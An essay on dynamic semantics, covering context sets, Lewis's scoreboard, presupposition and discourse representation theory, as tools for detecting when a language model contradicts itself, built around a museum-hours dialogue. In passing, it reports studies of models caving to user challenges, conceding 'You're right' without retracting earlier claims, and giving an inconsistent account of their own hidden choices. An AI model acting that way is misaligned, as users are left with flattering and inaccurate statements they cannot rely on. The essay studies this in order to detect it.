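# Dynamic semantics as a way to track a language model's commitments and catch self-contradiction

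## What a conversation puts on record

Dynamic semantics is a branch of linguistics and logic that treats each utterance as an instruction to change a shared record of the conversation. Van Eijck and Visser write in *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) that "meaning is context change potential", which means that to understand a sentence is to know how it would change the record. Linguists built the theory for conversations between people, but the same kind of record might also help catch a language model contradicting itself.

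Suppose a chatbot states one thing at turn 1 and the opposite at turn 12, and its developer wants a program to detect the contradiction. Li, Miao and colleagues found in *Firm or Fickle?* (2025) that many models change their answers when a user challenges them. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) cites a result from more than 200,000 simulated conversations, in which performance was 39% lower on average over several turns than in a single turn, and models failed to revise wrong assumptions even when later turns contradicted them. The same paper asks whether a program can check each new output, at that turn and with little delay, against the commitments already made in the conversation.

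The program would have to handle ordinary conversations like this one. A user asks a chatbot about a museum, and the model answers, "The museum is closed on Mondays. There is a café in it. It opens at nine every day." The user writes, "I thought the museum was open on Mondays." The model replies, "You're right, it is." Most readers will feel by the end that something has gone wrong, and some will already have paused at the sentences about the café. Describing what went wrong in terms a program could use requires some formal tools.

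### Assertion as ruling out possibilities

Much of that apparatus comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whose 1978 paper "Assertion" starts from possible worlds. A possible world is a way things could be, complete in every detail. A proposition is what a sentence expresses on a given occasion, and Stalnaker models it as a function from worlds to truth values, or equivalently as the set of worlds in which it is true. Sider's *Stalnaker on Assertion* illustrates this with three worlds that differ in who teaches a philosophy class: Ted Sider, Rachael Briggs or Crispin Wright. The proposition that Sider is the teacher is true in one of the three worlds. The proposition that the teacher is male is true in two, so a student who learns only that can rule out one world but still doesn't know who the teacher is.

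The common ground of a conversation is the set of propositions that the parties publicly treat as accepted for its purposes. The context set is the set of worlds compatible with all of those propositions, which Stalnaker calls the "live options". *Assertion Revisited* restates his account, in which an assertion is a proposal to exclude the worlds where the asserted proposition is false. Before the museum conversation begins, the museum is open on Mondays in some live options and closed in others. "The museum is closed on Mondays" is a proposal to discard the ones where it is open.

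An assertion is only a proposal because the hearer can object. It becomes common ground when the hearer accepts it, either by agreeing or by letting it pass. In the museum conversation, it is unclear whether the user ever accepts that the museum is closed. "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" could be an objection, in which case the closure never became common ground. It could also express surprise after accepting the correction.

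Two people can both know something without its being common ground between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails Fred that she will be in town, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about the visit, but it would be common ground between them only if she had written to them jointly. Common ground also doesn't require belief. Stalnaker counts supposing and positing among the ways of accepting a proposition, although he treats belief as the default. A developer can therefore record that a language model has put the closure forward without settling whether the model believes anything.

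Commitment is the more direct notion for catching self-contradiction. A speaker is committed to a proposition when they have publicly presented it as true and others can hold them to it, whatever the speaker believes. Marsili's *The definition of assertion* discusses an influential view that asserting a proposition involves committing oneself to its truth. *Scorekeeping* (2018) treats making this commitment and proposing to add to the common ground as complementary descriptions of the same practice. The difference matters if the user rejects the closure, because the model is still committed to it.

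But a program can't record every clause in the model's output as a commitment, because the model doesn't assert all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street." The speaker asserts the whole conditional but leaves open whether it is raining. Likewise, "If the museum is closed on Mondays, try Tuesday" contains the words of the model's first claim but doesn't commit the model to the museum being closed on Mondays.

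### Lewis's scoreboard

A year after Stalnaker's paper, the philosopher David Lewis proposed a broader picture of the record a conversation creates. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis 1979) compares conversation with baseball. The score of a baseball game, in Lewis's sense, consists of seven numbers: each team's runs, the half, the inning, the strikes, the balls and the outs. Rules determine how the players' behaviour changes the score, and the score in turn determines what counts as correct play. On Lewis's account, a conversation also has a score, but its components are things like sets of presupposed propositions and rankings of how salient various objects are.

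The salience ranking explains how "the cat" can change its reference during a conversation. While a cat called Bruce is dashing around the room, "the cat" refers to Bruce. After several sentences about Albert, a cat in New Zealand, it refers to Albert. A list of accepted propositions about cats would not be enough to determine which cat is meant.

Lewis pointed out that conversational score, unlike the score in baseball, can change to make a move acceptable. If a batter walks to first base after three balls, the count is still three. But if a speaker remarks out of the blue that all Fred's children are asleep, and nobody objects, the parties now take it for granted that Fred has children. Lewis called this accommodation.

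Accommodation makes a contradiction detector harder to build. Speakers can put more on the record than they assert, so a program that logs only assertions will miss some of what the parties now presuppose. But a program that accommodates too freely could adjust the score until "You're right, it is" counts as correct play, and then it would find nothing wrong. Lewis restricted his rule with the phrase "ceteris paribus and within certain limits" and conceded that he had not yet stated it very well, so a programmer would have to supply the limits.

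Lewis also considered what determines the score. One answer is that the rules and the history of play determine it, so a scoreboard can be wrong. Another is that the score is, by definition, whatever an authoritative scoreboard shows. A program for tracking a model's claims seems to need the first answer, because its developer must be able to find mistakes in the record. But Lewis thought this answer was harder to apply to conversation, because the rules we can state are probably incomplete and several different scores may fit the same history. Two programs could process the museum conversation without breaking any known rule and still produce different records of the model's commitments.

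### What a chat model keeps

Lewis assumed that people in conversation have mental representations of some kind that serve as a scoreboard. By default, a chat model's only store of claims is the transcript, the raw text of the conversation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so they must send the full history with each request. The model rereads that history at every turn. Anthropic also lets developers write earlier turns themselves and present them as the model's, so a detector that reads only the transcript would attribute those claims to the model too. An option in beta testing keeps the conversation on the server for a short time so that developers don't have to resend messages, but it does not extract claims from them.

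For example, *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) reproduces a game in which GPT-5.1 said it was thinking of a five-letter word and then told the player that the word contained no "A". When the player asked for complete honesty, the model said it had no word and that its earlier claim had been role-play. A model's description of its own workings is weak evidence, so it helps to have a measurement as well.

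In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a model to secretly pick one of ten numbers and had a second model ask it yes/no questions. After each turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which number the model had picked, so the probe never entered the main game. GPT-4o's pick changed at least once in every game, and in 43% of turns on average. A third model judging GPT-4o's public answers found no contradictions among them. The researchers report that the choices drifted unless the context stated the target. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may drift less, but any model that starts each turn from the text alone can keep a choice only in that text.

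So developers must add a record, meaning an explicit store of what the parties have asserted. *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a program that, after each answer, prompts the model to restate its claim as a logical formula, adds the formula to the store, and runs a solver, which decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* describes a failure in which the stored state remains consistent but the answer sent to the user violates it, so the program also has to compare the reply with the record.

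### Four cases that a detector may confuse

A speaker contradicts itself when its commitments cannot all be true and it has withdrawn none of them. GPT-4o's drifting numbers don't qualify, because the changes never appeared in its public answers. Three other things can look like self-contradiction in a transcript.

| Case | Museum example | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | The model answers "closed on Mondays", later "open on Mondays", and withdraws neither | |
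| Disagreement with the user | The model's claim is "closed"; the user's is "open" | The clashing claims belong to different speakers |
| Factual error | The model sticks to "closed", but the museum does open on Mondays | The model's claims fit together and clash with the world |
| Open change of mind | "I was wrong earlier. The museum is open on Mondays." | The model has withdrawn its first claim |

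Luo and colleagues formally define the first case. Two of the model's answers, $a_i$ and $a_j$, are inconsistent when $a_i \wedge a_j \models \bot$, meaning that together they entail a contradiction, "regardless of ground truth". Checking for consistency is attractive largely because a program can do it without knowing the museum's real hours. However, the check shows only that at least one of the claims is false, not which one. The definition also makes no exception for an answer that the model has openly taken back, and a detector without that exception will penalise models for correcting themselves.

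The cases can also overlap. If the museum does open on Mondays, the model's last reply corrects a factual error but may still be a self-contradiction.

### Why the museum conversation is hard

"It opens at nine every day", said of the café, does not negate "The museum is closed on Mondays", so a strictly logical check would find no contradiction. To find the clash, a program must add the premises that the café is inside the museum, that every day includes Monday, and that a café inside a closed building is also closed. The last premise is only a reasonable default, because some museum cafés have their own street door, and for those both claims can be true.

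All of this assumes that "it" refers to the café, which is the more likely reading because the café was introduced most recently. But the "it" in the previous sentence, "There is a café in it", referred to the museum. If the second "it" does too, the model has contradicted its first sentence outright, whereas the contradiction is debatable if "it" means the café.

"You're right, it is" has almost no content of its own, so the program has to work out that "it" is the museum and recover "open on Mondays" from the user's sentence. The reply then plainly contradicts the model's first claim. It is unclear whether the model has made a retraction, an open withdrawal of an earlier commitment, because it concedes the point to the user without mentioning that it had claimed the opposite. Treating the reply as a retraction makes the rest of the conversation easier to interpret, since a museum that opens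 on Mondays can have a café that opens every day.

Models also give way like this in less trivial conversations. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) tested models from October 2025 and February 2026 in dialogues of 20 successive challenges. The models defended their claims at first but gave in after the challenger led them into contradictions. They then withdrew the claim under attack and kept the conversational commitments that the challenger had used against it.

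There are five main views of what a record should contain: the set of possibilities still open, a description of the things mentioned, a separate list of commitments for each speaker, a store of claims with the reasons for each, or only the transcript. They differ on whether a program can turn ordinary sentences into claims that it can check, whether a separate record catches more contradictions than the transcript alone, whether anyone can tell a contradiction from a change of mind, and whether a person and a language model share a context at all.

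## First view: the record is the set of possibilities still open

The simplest candidate for the record is Stalnaker's context set, the set of possible worlds compatible with every claim accepted so far. The set shrinks as claims are accepted, and if no worlds are left, the claims on the record contradict each other.

### The rules for updating

Write $C$ for the context set before a sentence and $C[\varphi]$ for the context set after an update with the sentence $\varphi$. For a simple claim $p$, the rule is:

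$$C[p] = C \cap p$$

On the right-hand side, $p$ stands for the set of worlds where the claim is true, and $\cap$ is intersection, so the update keeps only the worlds of $C$ in which the claim is true. Nouwen, Brasoveanu, van Eijck and Visser, in the 2016 revision of *Dynamic Semantics*, give rules for building up complex sentences, including these three:

$$C[\text{not } \varphi] = C \setminus C[\varphi]$$

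$$C[\varphi \text{ and } \psi] = C[\varphi][\psi]$$

$$C[\text{if } \varphi \text{ then } \psi] = C[\text{not } \varphi] \cup C[\varphi][\psi]$$

To update with "not $\varphi$", the program removes the worlds that would survive an update with $\varphi$. To update with "$\varphi$ and $\psi$", it updates with $\varphi$ and then updates the result with $\psi$. To update with "if $\varphi$, then $\psi$", it keeps the worlds where $\varphi$ is false and those that survive updating with $\varphi$ and then $\psi$.

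A context supports a sentence when updating with it changes nothing, so that $C[\varphi] = C$. Once the parties accept that the museum is closed on Mondays, the context supports that claim, and repeating it removes no more worlds. A sentence is inconsistent with a context when the update removes every world, so that $C[\varphi] = \varnothing$. Most useful claims remove some worlds and leave others. In *Defaults in Update Semantics* (1996), the logician Frank Veltman extends the idea to a series of sentences. A series is consistent if at least one context still has worlds left after it is updated with each sentence in turn.

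Applied papers sometimes confuse support with consistency. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (Bingham 2026) calls a context consistent with an utterance when $C[\varphi] = C$, as does an earlier version of the work, *A Multimodal Framework for Aligning Human Linguistic Descriptions with Visual Perceptual Data*. That condition defines support, whereas consistency requires only that $C[\varphi]$ not be empty. A contradiction detector that used the support condition would flag "The museum is closed on Mondays" at turn 1, because the claim adds information and so changes the context. After a real contradiction had emptied the context, the same detector would approve every later sentence, because no update can change the empty set.

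### Counting worlds in the museum conversation

Suppose the program tracks three yes/no facts: whether the museum is open on Mondays, whether the café is inside the museum, and whether the café is open on Mondays. Assume there is only one café, either inside the museum or next door. Three independent facts give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ worlds. The table shows how many worlds are left after each of the model's claims if the user objects to none of them and the second "it" refers to the café.

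| The model's claim | Worlds left, no background rule | Worlds left, with background rule |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 8 | 7 |
| "The museum is closed on Mondays." | 4 | 3 |
| "There is a café in it." | 2 | 1 |
| "It opens at nine every day." | 1 | 0 |
| "You're right, it is." | 0 | 0 |

Without a background rule, the three opening claims leave one world, in which the museum is closed on Mondays and the café inside it is open. The claims are therefore consistent under the definitions. The program finds a contradiction only at the last reply, which removes that world.

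A developer can add the missing premise about buildings as a rule that a café inside the museum opens only when the museum does. The rule excludes just one of the eight worlds, but that is the only world the opening claims would otherwise leave. With the rule, the three claims reduce the remaining worlds from seven to three, then one, then none, and the program detects the clash when it reaches the café's opening hours. The result is the same if the developer adds the rule after the three claims, because it then removes the last world.

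Given the rule, any two of the opening claims are compatible, but all three can't be true together. The museum can be closed with a café inside it if the café is closed too. The museum can be closed while the café is open if the café is next door. And the café can be inside and open if the museum is open. A detector that compared the model's claims only two at a time would therefore miss the contradiction.

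But the rule is too strict for museums whose café has its own street door. Veltman's paper has a weaker kind of rule for what is normally the case. In his system, "cafés inside closed museums are normally closed" and "this is a café inside a closed museum" support only the conclusion that the café is presumably closed. If the model then states that the café opens every day, the presumption lapses and the context still contains worlds. A program using this rule could warn that the café is an exception, but it would not find a contradiction. The developer must choose between a hard rule that will sometimes flag a good answer and a soft one that gives a weaker warning.

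### "Might" and the order of claims

Chatbots hedge a lot, and "The museum might be open on Mondays" doesn't rule out any particular state of the museum. Veltman treats "might" as a test on the context:

$$C[\text{might } \varphi] = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } C[\varphi] \neq \varnothing \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If $\varphi$ is true in at least one world in the context, the context passes the test and stays the same. Otherwise, the result is the empty set.

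This makes the order of claims matter. Without the background rule, there are eight worlds, and the museum is open on Mondays in four of them. "The museum might be open on Mondays" therefore leaves all eight, and "The museum is closed on Mondays" then leaves four. In the reverse order, "closed" leaves only the four worlds where the museum is closed, so "might be open" fails and leaves none. Veltman gives the example of someone who hears a knock and thinks "Maybe it's John", then finds that it's Mary. That sequence is not odd, but adding "Maybe it's John" again afterwards would be. A detector that ignored sentence order would have to treat the two museum sequences the same way.

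The philosopher Daniel Rothschild, in an online note called *Veltman's Epistemic modals*, doubts that this sensitivity to order has important empirical implications. He considers coherence as well as consistency. A series of sentences is coherent if some context is left unchanged by every sentence in it. The context must contain at least one world, because every sentence leaves the empty set unchanged. "Might be open" followed by "is closed" is consistent but not coherent, because any such context that supports "is closed" fails the test for "might be open". Coherence helps explain why, as the philosopher Seth Yalcin observed, "Suppose it's raining and it might not be raining" sounds wrong in either order.

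A detector could plausibly use both coherence and consistency. Within one sentence, a model has usually received no new information between the two halves, so the detector can require coherence. Across turns, the model may have retrieved new information, so consistency is the fairer standard. However, a model that moves from "might be open" to "is closed" without any new information will still pass the consistency test.

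Another complaint is that the test makes "might" close to empty. Dekker points out in *There is something about might* that assertions are supposed to contribute to the common ground, whereas a successful test adds nothing. On the test account, the hearer can only agree or disagree that $\varphi$ is consistent with what the parties have already accepted. A tourist who hears that the museum might be open on Mondays would normally take this as a reason to check before giving up on the visit, but the context set doesn't record that reason.

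A failed test leaves no possibilities open, but people don't behave as if that had happened. If someone says the museum might be open after everyone has agreed that it is closed, the others probably take the speaker to be questioning whether it is closed. Rothschild concludes that the semantics needs a further account of how speakers use these tests to communicate. A developer could start by treating the empty result as a warning and keeping the earlier context.

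### Presuppositions as conditions on the context

The update rules so far give a result for every context, but the linguist Irene Heim proposed in 1983 that some sentences can update only certain contexts. "John stopped smoking", for example, presupposes that he used to smoke. In another note, *Presupposition*, Rothschild represents the sentence as a partial function, one that gives no output for some inputs. If John used to smoke in every world of the context, the update removes the worlds where he still smokes. The update has no result if the context includes even one world where he never smoked.

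An update can produce an empty context, which means that the claims conflict, or it can be undefined, which means that the context doesn't yet contain what the sentence presupposes. A program must distinguish these outcomes, or it will report a contradiction whenever a speaker mentions something new in passing.

Suppose the model had skipped its second sentence and followed "The museum is closed on Mondays" directly with "The museum's café opens at nine every day". The first sentence leaves four worlds, and the café is inside the museum in only two of them, so the next update is undefined. A human hearer would accept that there is a café and carry on. Heim's version of accommodation does the same in two steps. It updates the context with the presupposition, which reduces the four worlds to two, and then with the sentence, which leaves one. The café's location is now on the record, although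 the model never asserted it.

The rules for complex sentences determine when a presupposition must already be on the record. "The museum has a café, and the museum's café opens at nine" doesn't require the record to include a café beforehand, because the first half of the sentence supplies that information. The same is true of "If the museum has a café, the museum's café opens at nine", so a program that follows the rules won't add a café to the record because of that conditional.

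Accommodation also has limits that Lewis left unstated. One is that it applies only when the context doesn't satisfy the presupposition but is compatible with it, as Simons explains in *On Heim's approach to the Projection Problem for Presuppositions* (2022). If the model has already said that the museum has no café, a program can't make "The museum's café opens at nine" acceptable by adding the information that there is one, because that would remove every remaining world.

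There can still be several ways to accommodate within this limit. Suppose the model opens a conversation with "The museum's café isn't open on Mondays." Global accommodation first adds the café to the context, which reduces eight worlds to four, and the sentence then reduces them to two. Local accommodation adds the café only while working out which worlds to remove. In two worlds the café is both inside the museum and open on Mondays, so the program removes those and keeps six. If the model then says, "There is no café in the museum," this is a contradiction after global accommodation, but after local accommodation it is consistent and leaves four worlds.

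So the same two sentences can contradict each other or not depending on how they are read, and the text doesn't settle which reading is right. Simons suggests that local accommodation may only be a formal model of the available readings, since it seems implausible that speakers carry out such procedures in complicated cases. If she is right, a developer can use the theory to identify which readings to consider, but not to determine which one a particular speaker meant.

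Heim's conditions can also be weaker than what people infer. Aloni (2022), in *Dynamics in Language*, works through "If John moved to the US then he stopped smoking". The rules require only that the context supports "if John moved to the US, then he used to smoke". Most hearers would conclude that John used to smoke, whether or not he moved. *Projection or admittance* examines this mismatch, known as the proviso problem. If the speaker then said that John had never smoked, a program that had added only the weaker condition would detect no conflict and would infer that he hadn't moved to the US.

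Heim argued that the truth conditions of "and" determine its update rule, but Simons reports the philosopher Scott Soames's reply that $C[A][B]$, $C[B][A]$ and $C[A] \cap C[B]$ all produce the right truth conditions, although they predict different presuppositions for the whole sentence. A theorist therefore has to stipulate the order of processing. Veltman uses $C[A] \cap C[B]$, which is harmless in his formal language because "might" never appears inside "and". But if a programmer copied that rule into a richer language, "The museum is closed on Mondays and it might be open on Mondays" would pass as consistent, whereas successive updates would leave no worlds.

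### What plain intersection can express

A theorem by the logician Johan van Benthem draws a line between updates that are just intersection and those that aren't. In Aloni's presentation, a system of updates is intersective exactly when it has two properties. It must be eliminative, meaning that an update never adds worlds:

$$C[\varphi] \subseteq C$$

It must also be distributive, meaning that a program could update each world separately, pool the results and get the same answer:

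$$C[\varphi] = \bigcup_{w \in C} \{w\}[\varphi]$$

Ordinary claims about opening hours have both properties, and so do claims built from them with "not", "and", "or" and "if" under the rules above. "Might" is eliminative but not distributive. In a context with two worlds, one where the museum is open on Mondays and one where it is closed, "The museum might be open on Mondays" keeps both. If a program tested each world separately, it would remove the closed one, so "might be open" would have the same effect as "is open".

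Presuppositions are not distributive either, because they place a condition on the context as a whole. Retraction is not even eliminative, because it has to restore worlds that an earlier claim removed. A context set doesn't store which claim removed them, and this is the main objection raised under the fourth view. Introducing something for later pronouns to refer to also requires more than removing worlds, and the second view covers this.

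Veltman concedes that "the dynamic approach has nothing to offer over and above the static approach" for claims that plain intersection covers. Aloni shows that a system limited to such claims has the same valid arguments as classical logic. The museum's three opening claims and the background rule are all of this kind, so an ordinary solver given the same four formulas would also find the clash. Some philosophers argue that ordinary semantics plus a good theory of conversation can handle presuppositions and "might" as well. This dispute matters less to a developer, whose program must handle those expressions correctly whether the rule belongs to semantics or to a theory of conversation.

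### The case for the view

The strongest argument for the context set is that it needs no separate theory of contradiction. Once a developer has defined how each sentence changes the context, a contradiction is whatever leaves the set empty, so the developer doesn't have to calibrate a similarity score or train a classifier. The test covers the whole conversation at once, so it finds clashes among three or more claims even when every pair is compatible.

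The view is also compositional, so the update for a sentence follows from its parts and the way they combine. A program with rules for "not" and "if" can process a sentence that nobody has uttered before. The result is exact, in that two programs that start with the same worlds and the same formulas must finish with the same context. This helps with Lewis's worry that several different scores might fit the same history, but only after something has turned the English into formulas and settled the choices about accommodation.

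### The costs

Once a contradiction empties the context, the record stops being useful. Every update of the empty set returns the empty set, so the empty context supports every sentence. In the right-hand column of the table, the model's remark about the café removes the last world before the model says, "You're right, it is." That reply is the most obvious contradiction in the conversation, but it doesn't change the record. A program can save a copy of the context before each update and go back to the last one that still had worlds in it. But this discards whichever claim came last, and in the museum conversation the earlier claim may be the mistaken one.

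Veltman's update rules identify conflicts but, as he says explicitly, don't cover revision. If the museum opens on Mondays and an agent's information rules that out, the agent should change its information so that it can accept the fact.

Another problem is that the context set represents speakers as if they saw every consequence of what they accept. The context supports any claim that is true in all the remaining worlds, even if no one has thought of it. After the model's first two claims and the background rule, the context supports "The café is closed on Mondays", although that claim does not appear in the model's output. Even before any claims are made, the context supports every mathematical truth, because those hold in all possible worlds. False arithmetic causes a more serious problem. Suppose the model outputs the claim that the museum has 17 rooms on each of its three floors, 41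 in all. Three times 17 is not 41 in any possible world, so this small error would eliminate every remaining world, and with them all the information recorded about opening hours.

Veltman would reply that his notions are "normative rather than descriptive". They concern what an agent in a given state of information should accept, which the agent may not in fact accept. This is a reasonable answer for catching contradictions, since a developer wants to hold the model to the consequences of its claims even if the model has missed them. It works less well for explaining the result to a user. If the model's statements only implied that the café was closed on Mondays, a program that reported "you said the café was closed on Mondays" would be wrong. The program could make this error because the context set does not separate the model's own words from what follows from them.

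The number of worlds is the more practical problem, because each independent yes/no fact doubles it. If a chatbot makes three independent claims in each of 12 answers, the program starts with $2^{36}$ worlds, or about 69 billion. Veltman proved that whether sentences are consistent depends only on the basic facts that occur in them, so a program can ignore the museum's gift shop until someone mentions it. It can also store formulas and use a solver to check whether at least one world satisfies them all, without listing the worlds. For ordinary claims, this gives the same verdicts as tracking the worlds themselves, although a solver can still take a very long time on some sets of formulas.

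### A system that tracks names for shapes

Bingham's two papers apply set updates to a small domain, recordings of a game in which one player, the director, describes one of 12 abstract shapes and the other, the matcher, has to pick it out. The shapes are tangrams, silhouettes made of simple geometric pieces. They have no standard names, but pairs of people tend to settle on short ones over several rounds. Bingham built a program to play the matcher, partly because other researchers had found that leading vision-language models fail to reuse expressions that have already worked.

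The program keeps three sets of pairings between expressions and shapes: those it has committed to, those that might hold, and those it has ruled out. In Bingham's example with four shapes, "lady facing right diamond head" fits two of them, so the program records both as possible. "Pointy feet" then fits only one, and the program commits to it. Storing pairings takes much less memory than listing worlds. If each of 12 names belongs to a different shape, there are 479,001,600 ways to match them.

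The formulas in the papers need some repair before anyone reuses them. They update each set by intersection, but the worked example starts with empty sets and adds pairings to them, which intersection can't do. Intersection is the right operation for a set of worlds, which shrinks as the parties agree on more, but not for a list of agreed pairings, which has to grow.

The program works out which shape a description fits by searching the web for images and comparing them with the shapes. Given a single description, its first choice was correct 41.66% of the time, compared with 8.33% for random guessing. But some searches returned the target shape itself. When Bingham filtered out images that closely resembled any of the shapes, accuracy fell to 29.2%. People playing the same game were correct about 77% of the time without discussion and 80% with it. Bingham's earlier paper put human accuracy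 at 20% and presented the program as superior. Bingham corrects this in the later paper, explaining that 20% was the human error rate.

These figures mostly measure the image matching and test set updates very little, because they come from single descriptions, before the program has any earlier turns to combine. For the same reason, the mistaken definition of consistency probably didn't affect them. Bingham's experiments vary the image search and the comparison method, but none tests the program without the three sets.

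The domain is also far simpler than a conversation about a museum. Every fact on the record pairs an expression with the shape it refers to, and there are only 12 shapes. The program processes recorded games and produces no dialogue, so it has no claims of its own to contradict. It also cannot undo a pairing once it has committed to it, and Bingham acknowledges that, with accuracy this low, the program may commit to many wrong ones.

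## Second view: the record describes the things mentioned

The world counts in the museum example were based on the assumptions that there was one café and that the second "it" referred to that café. A context set contains worlds but no entry for the café, so a program that stored only the set couldn't look up what the pronoun refers to. On the second view, the record should also list the things mentioned in the conversation. Each entry is a discourse referent, which later pronouns and descriptions can refer to.

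Hans Kamp proposed a record of this kind in 1981 as part of discourse representation theory. Irene Heim independently developed a very similar one in 1982. Her theory is called file change semantics because she compared the record to a file with one card for each thing mentioned.

### Why two separate propositions lose the café

Suppose a program translates each sentence into logic separately. "There is a café in it" becomes $\exists y(\text{café}(y) \wedge \text{in}(y, m))$, where $m$ is the museum, and "It opens at nine" becomes $\text{opens-at-nine}(y)$. The quantifier $\exists y$ covers only the first formula, so the $y$ in the second has no connection to the café. As Nouwen and colleagues point out, "Mary met a student yesterday. He needed help" means the same as a single sentence about a student who needed help, but translating the two sentences separately loses that meaning.

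Completing the second formula as "something opens at nine" would make it too weak. It would be true even if only a bakery across the road opened at nine, so the record would not conflict with the museum and the café both being closed. Treating "a café" as a name doesn't work either, because "The museum doesn't have a café" means that it has no café at all, not that it lacks a particular one. A developer could translate the whole conversation as one long formula, but only once it had ended, and a detector has to check each reply as it arrives.

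### Building the record box by box

Kamp's solution is a discourse representation structure, often drawn as a box, which contains a set of referents and a set of conditions on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) describes a three-step version as standard. The program builds a box for the new sentence, merges it with the existing box by pooling their contents, then links each pronoun to an earlier referent.

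The museum conversation begins with "the museum", which matches nothing on the record, so the program adds a referent for it:

$$[\,x : \text{museum}(x),\ \text{closed-Mondays}(x)\,]$$

The second sentence has its own box, in which the underlined referent stands for "it" and still needs a link:

$$[\,y, \underline{u} : \text{café}(y),\ \text{in}(y, u)\,]$$

A café can't be inside itself, so $u$ must be the museum. After the merge, the record is:

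$$[\,x, y : \text{museum}(x),\ \text{closed-Mondays}(x),\ \text{café}(y),\ \text{in}(y, x)\,]$$

"It opens at nine every day" adds $[\,\underline{v} : \text{opens-at-nine-daily}(v)\,]$. The program can then set $v = y$, meaning the café opens at nine every day, or $v = x$, meaning the museum does.

A box is true if its referents can be matched to real things so that every condition holds, and contradictory if no possible situation allows such a match. With $v = x$, the box is contradictory on its own, but with $v = y$ it is contradictory only given the background rule about cafés inside closed museums. A developer who accepts that rule doesn't need to settle what "it" refers to, because both boxes are contradictory. Without the rule, the result depends on what "it" refers to, and the program could prompt the model to specify.

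The user's "I thought the museum was open on Mondays" describes an earlier belief, so the claim about opening hours goes in a smaller box for that belief. To interpret "You're right, it is", the program recovers the missing words from the user's sentence, then adds $\text{open-Mondays}(x)$ to the main box. The main box now contains both "closed" and "open" for the same $x$.

The context set would by now be empty, but a contradictory box keeps all its conditions, so a developer can see which ones clash. The conditions also stay close to the sentences that introduced them, so the program is less likely to attribute to the model a claim that merely follows from what it said. But a basic box doesn't record who asserted each condition, and merging only adds conditions, so handling a retraction requires another mechanism.

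Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's dynamic predicate logic (1991) gets the same result without boxes. Its contexts contain assignments, which give each variable a value. Suppose the only things under discussion are a museum, a café and a bakery. "There is a café" first resets $y$, which produces one assignment for each of the three, and then keeps the one where $y$ is a café. Every later condition on $y$ applies to that café until something resets $y$ again. This makes the following equivalence valid even when $y$ occurs in $\phi$, which ordinary logic doesn't allow:

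$$\exists y(\psi \wedge \phi) \;\leftrightarrow\; \exists y(\psi) \wedge \phi$$

A reset creates new values, so this kind of update isn't plain intersection. A programmer also has to choose a new variable for each new thing, since reusing $y$ for the bakery would overwrite the café.

### Which referents later pronouns can use

Some sentences mention a café without making it available to later pronouns. Kamp's theory represents "not", "if", "every" and "or" with boxes inside the main box. Under its accessibility rules, a pronoun can refer to something in its own box or in a box that surrounds it, and a pronoun in the "then" part of a conditional can also refer to something in the "if" part. Otherwise, a pronoun can't refer to something inside a nested box that has already closed.

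| Sentence | Can "it" refer to the café? |
|---|---|
| "The museum has a café." | Yes, in any later sentence |
| "The museum doesn't have a café." | Not in later sentences |
| "If the museum has a café, it sells soup." | Only within the conditional |
| "Every museum that has a café advertises it." | Only within the sentence |
| "Either the museum has a café, or it is next door." | No, not even in the second half |

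The rules follow from the truth conditions. "The museum doesn't have a café" is true when nothing fits the description of a café in the museum, so a later "it" has nothing to refer to.

A detector can use this. Suppose the model outputs "The museum is closed on Mondays. It doesn't have a café. It opens at nine every day." The last "it" can only refer to the museum, so the model has contradicted itself about Mondays. The detector can find this contradiction without a rule about whether a café can open when its museum is closed. A detector that added a referent for every noun would probably link "it" to the nonexistent café.

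The basic rules have exceptions. "It's not true that the museum doesn't have a café. It's on the ground floor" is acceptable, although the rules put the café inside two closed boxes. So is "Either the museum has no café, or it's well hidden." A program that applied the rules strictly would fail to link "it" to the café in either example.

Even when the rules work, they only narrow down what a pronoun can refer to. Both the museum and the café are accessible to the second "it", so another method is needed to choose between them. A developer might use a language model for this, but *Human-Like Anaphor Resolution in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which general-purpose models often did worse than specialised systems at linking expressions that refer to the same thing.

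### The same thing at the same time

"The dog is brown" and "the animal is white" contradict each other if the animal is the dog, but not if it's a cat. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) uses this pair to show how quickly reference complicates judgements about contradiction. In a box, this depends on whether the record contains $x = z$, where $x$ is the dog and $z$ is the animal. The same applies when a user asks about two museums, or about two brothers whom a bare list of claims might merge into one person.

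The record must also track time, because "The museum was closed in March" and "The museum is open" can both be true. Discourse representation theory therefore has referents for events and times too, and it treats tense much like a pronoun. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pedro tried to kiss Juanita yesterday, and she slapped him. The past tense of "slapped" refers back to the attempted kiss, so readers assume that the slap came right after it.

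A program that ignored tense would wrongly flag the two claims about March and today as a contradiction. But if the program gave every sentence its own time, it would miss real contradictions. Suppose the model outputs "Last year the museum was closed on Mondays. It opened at nine every day." The second sentence is still about last year, so the claims conflict.

### Do language models follow the accessibility rules?

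A program needs something to turn English into boxes, and a language model is the obvious candidate. In *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models are sensitive to the rules. They used four Llama 3 models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters and two older OpenAI models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. They measured the probability each model assigned to the acceptable and unacceptable texts in each pair. They also asked 104 people to choose the better text, and kept the answers of the 85 who passed an attention check.

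One experiment compared "A farmer worked in the field. He dreamed of the harvest" with a version that began "Every farmer". Moving the pronoun into a separate sentence should make the text sound worse after "every farmer" than after "a farmer", and people's choices fitted this prediction almost perfectly. The Llama models followed the pattern in about 75% of cases, and the OpenAI models followed it less often but still more than chance. When "if" or "whenever" replaced "every", the models scored almost perfectly, while people were less consistent.

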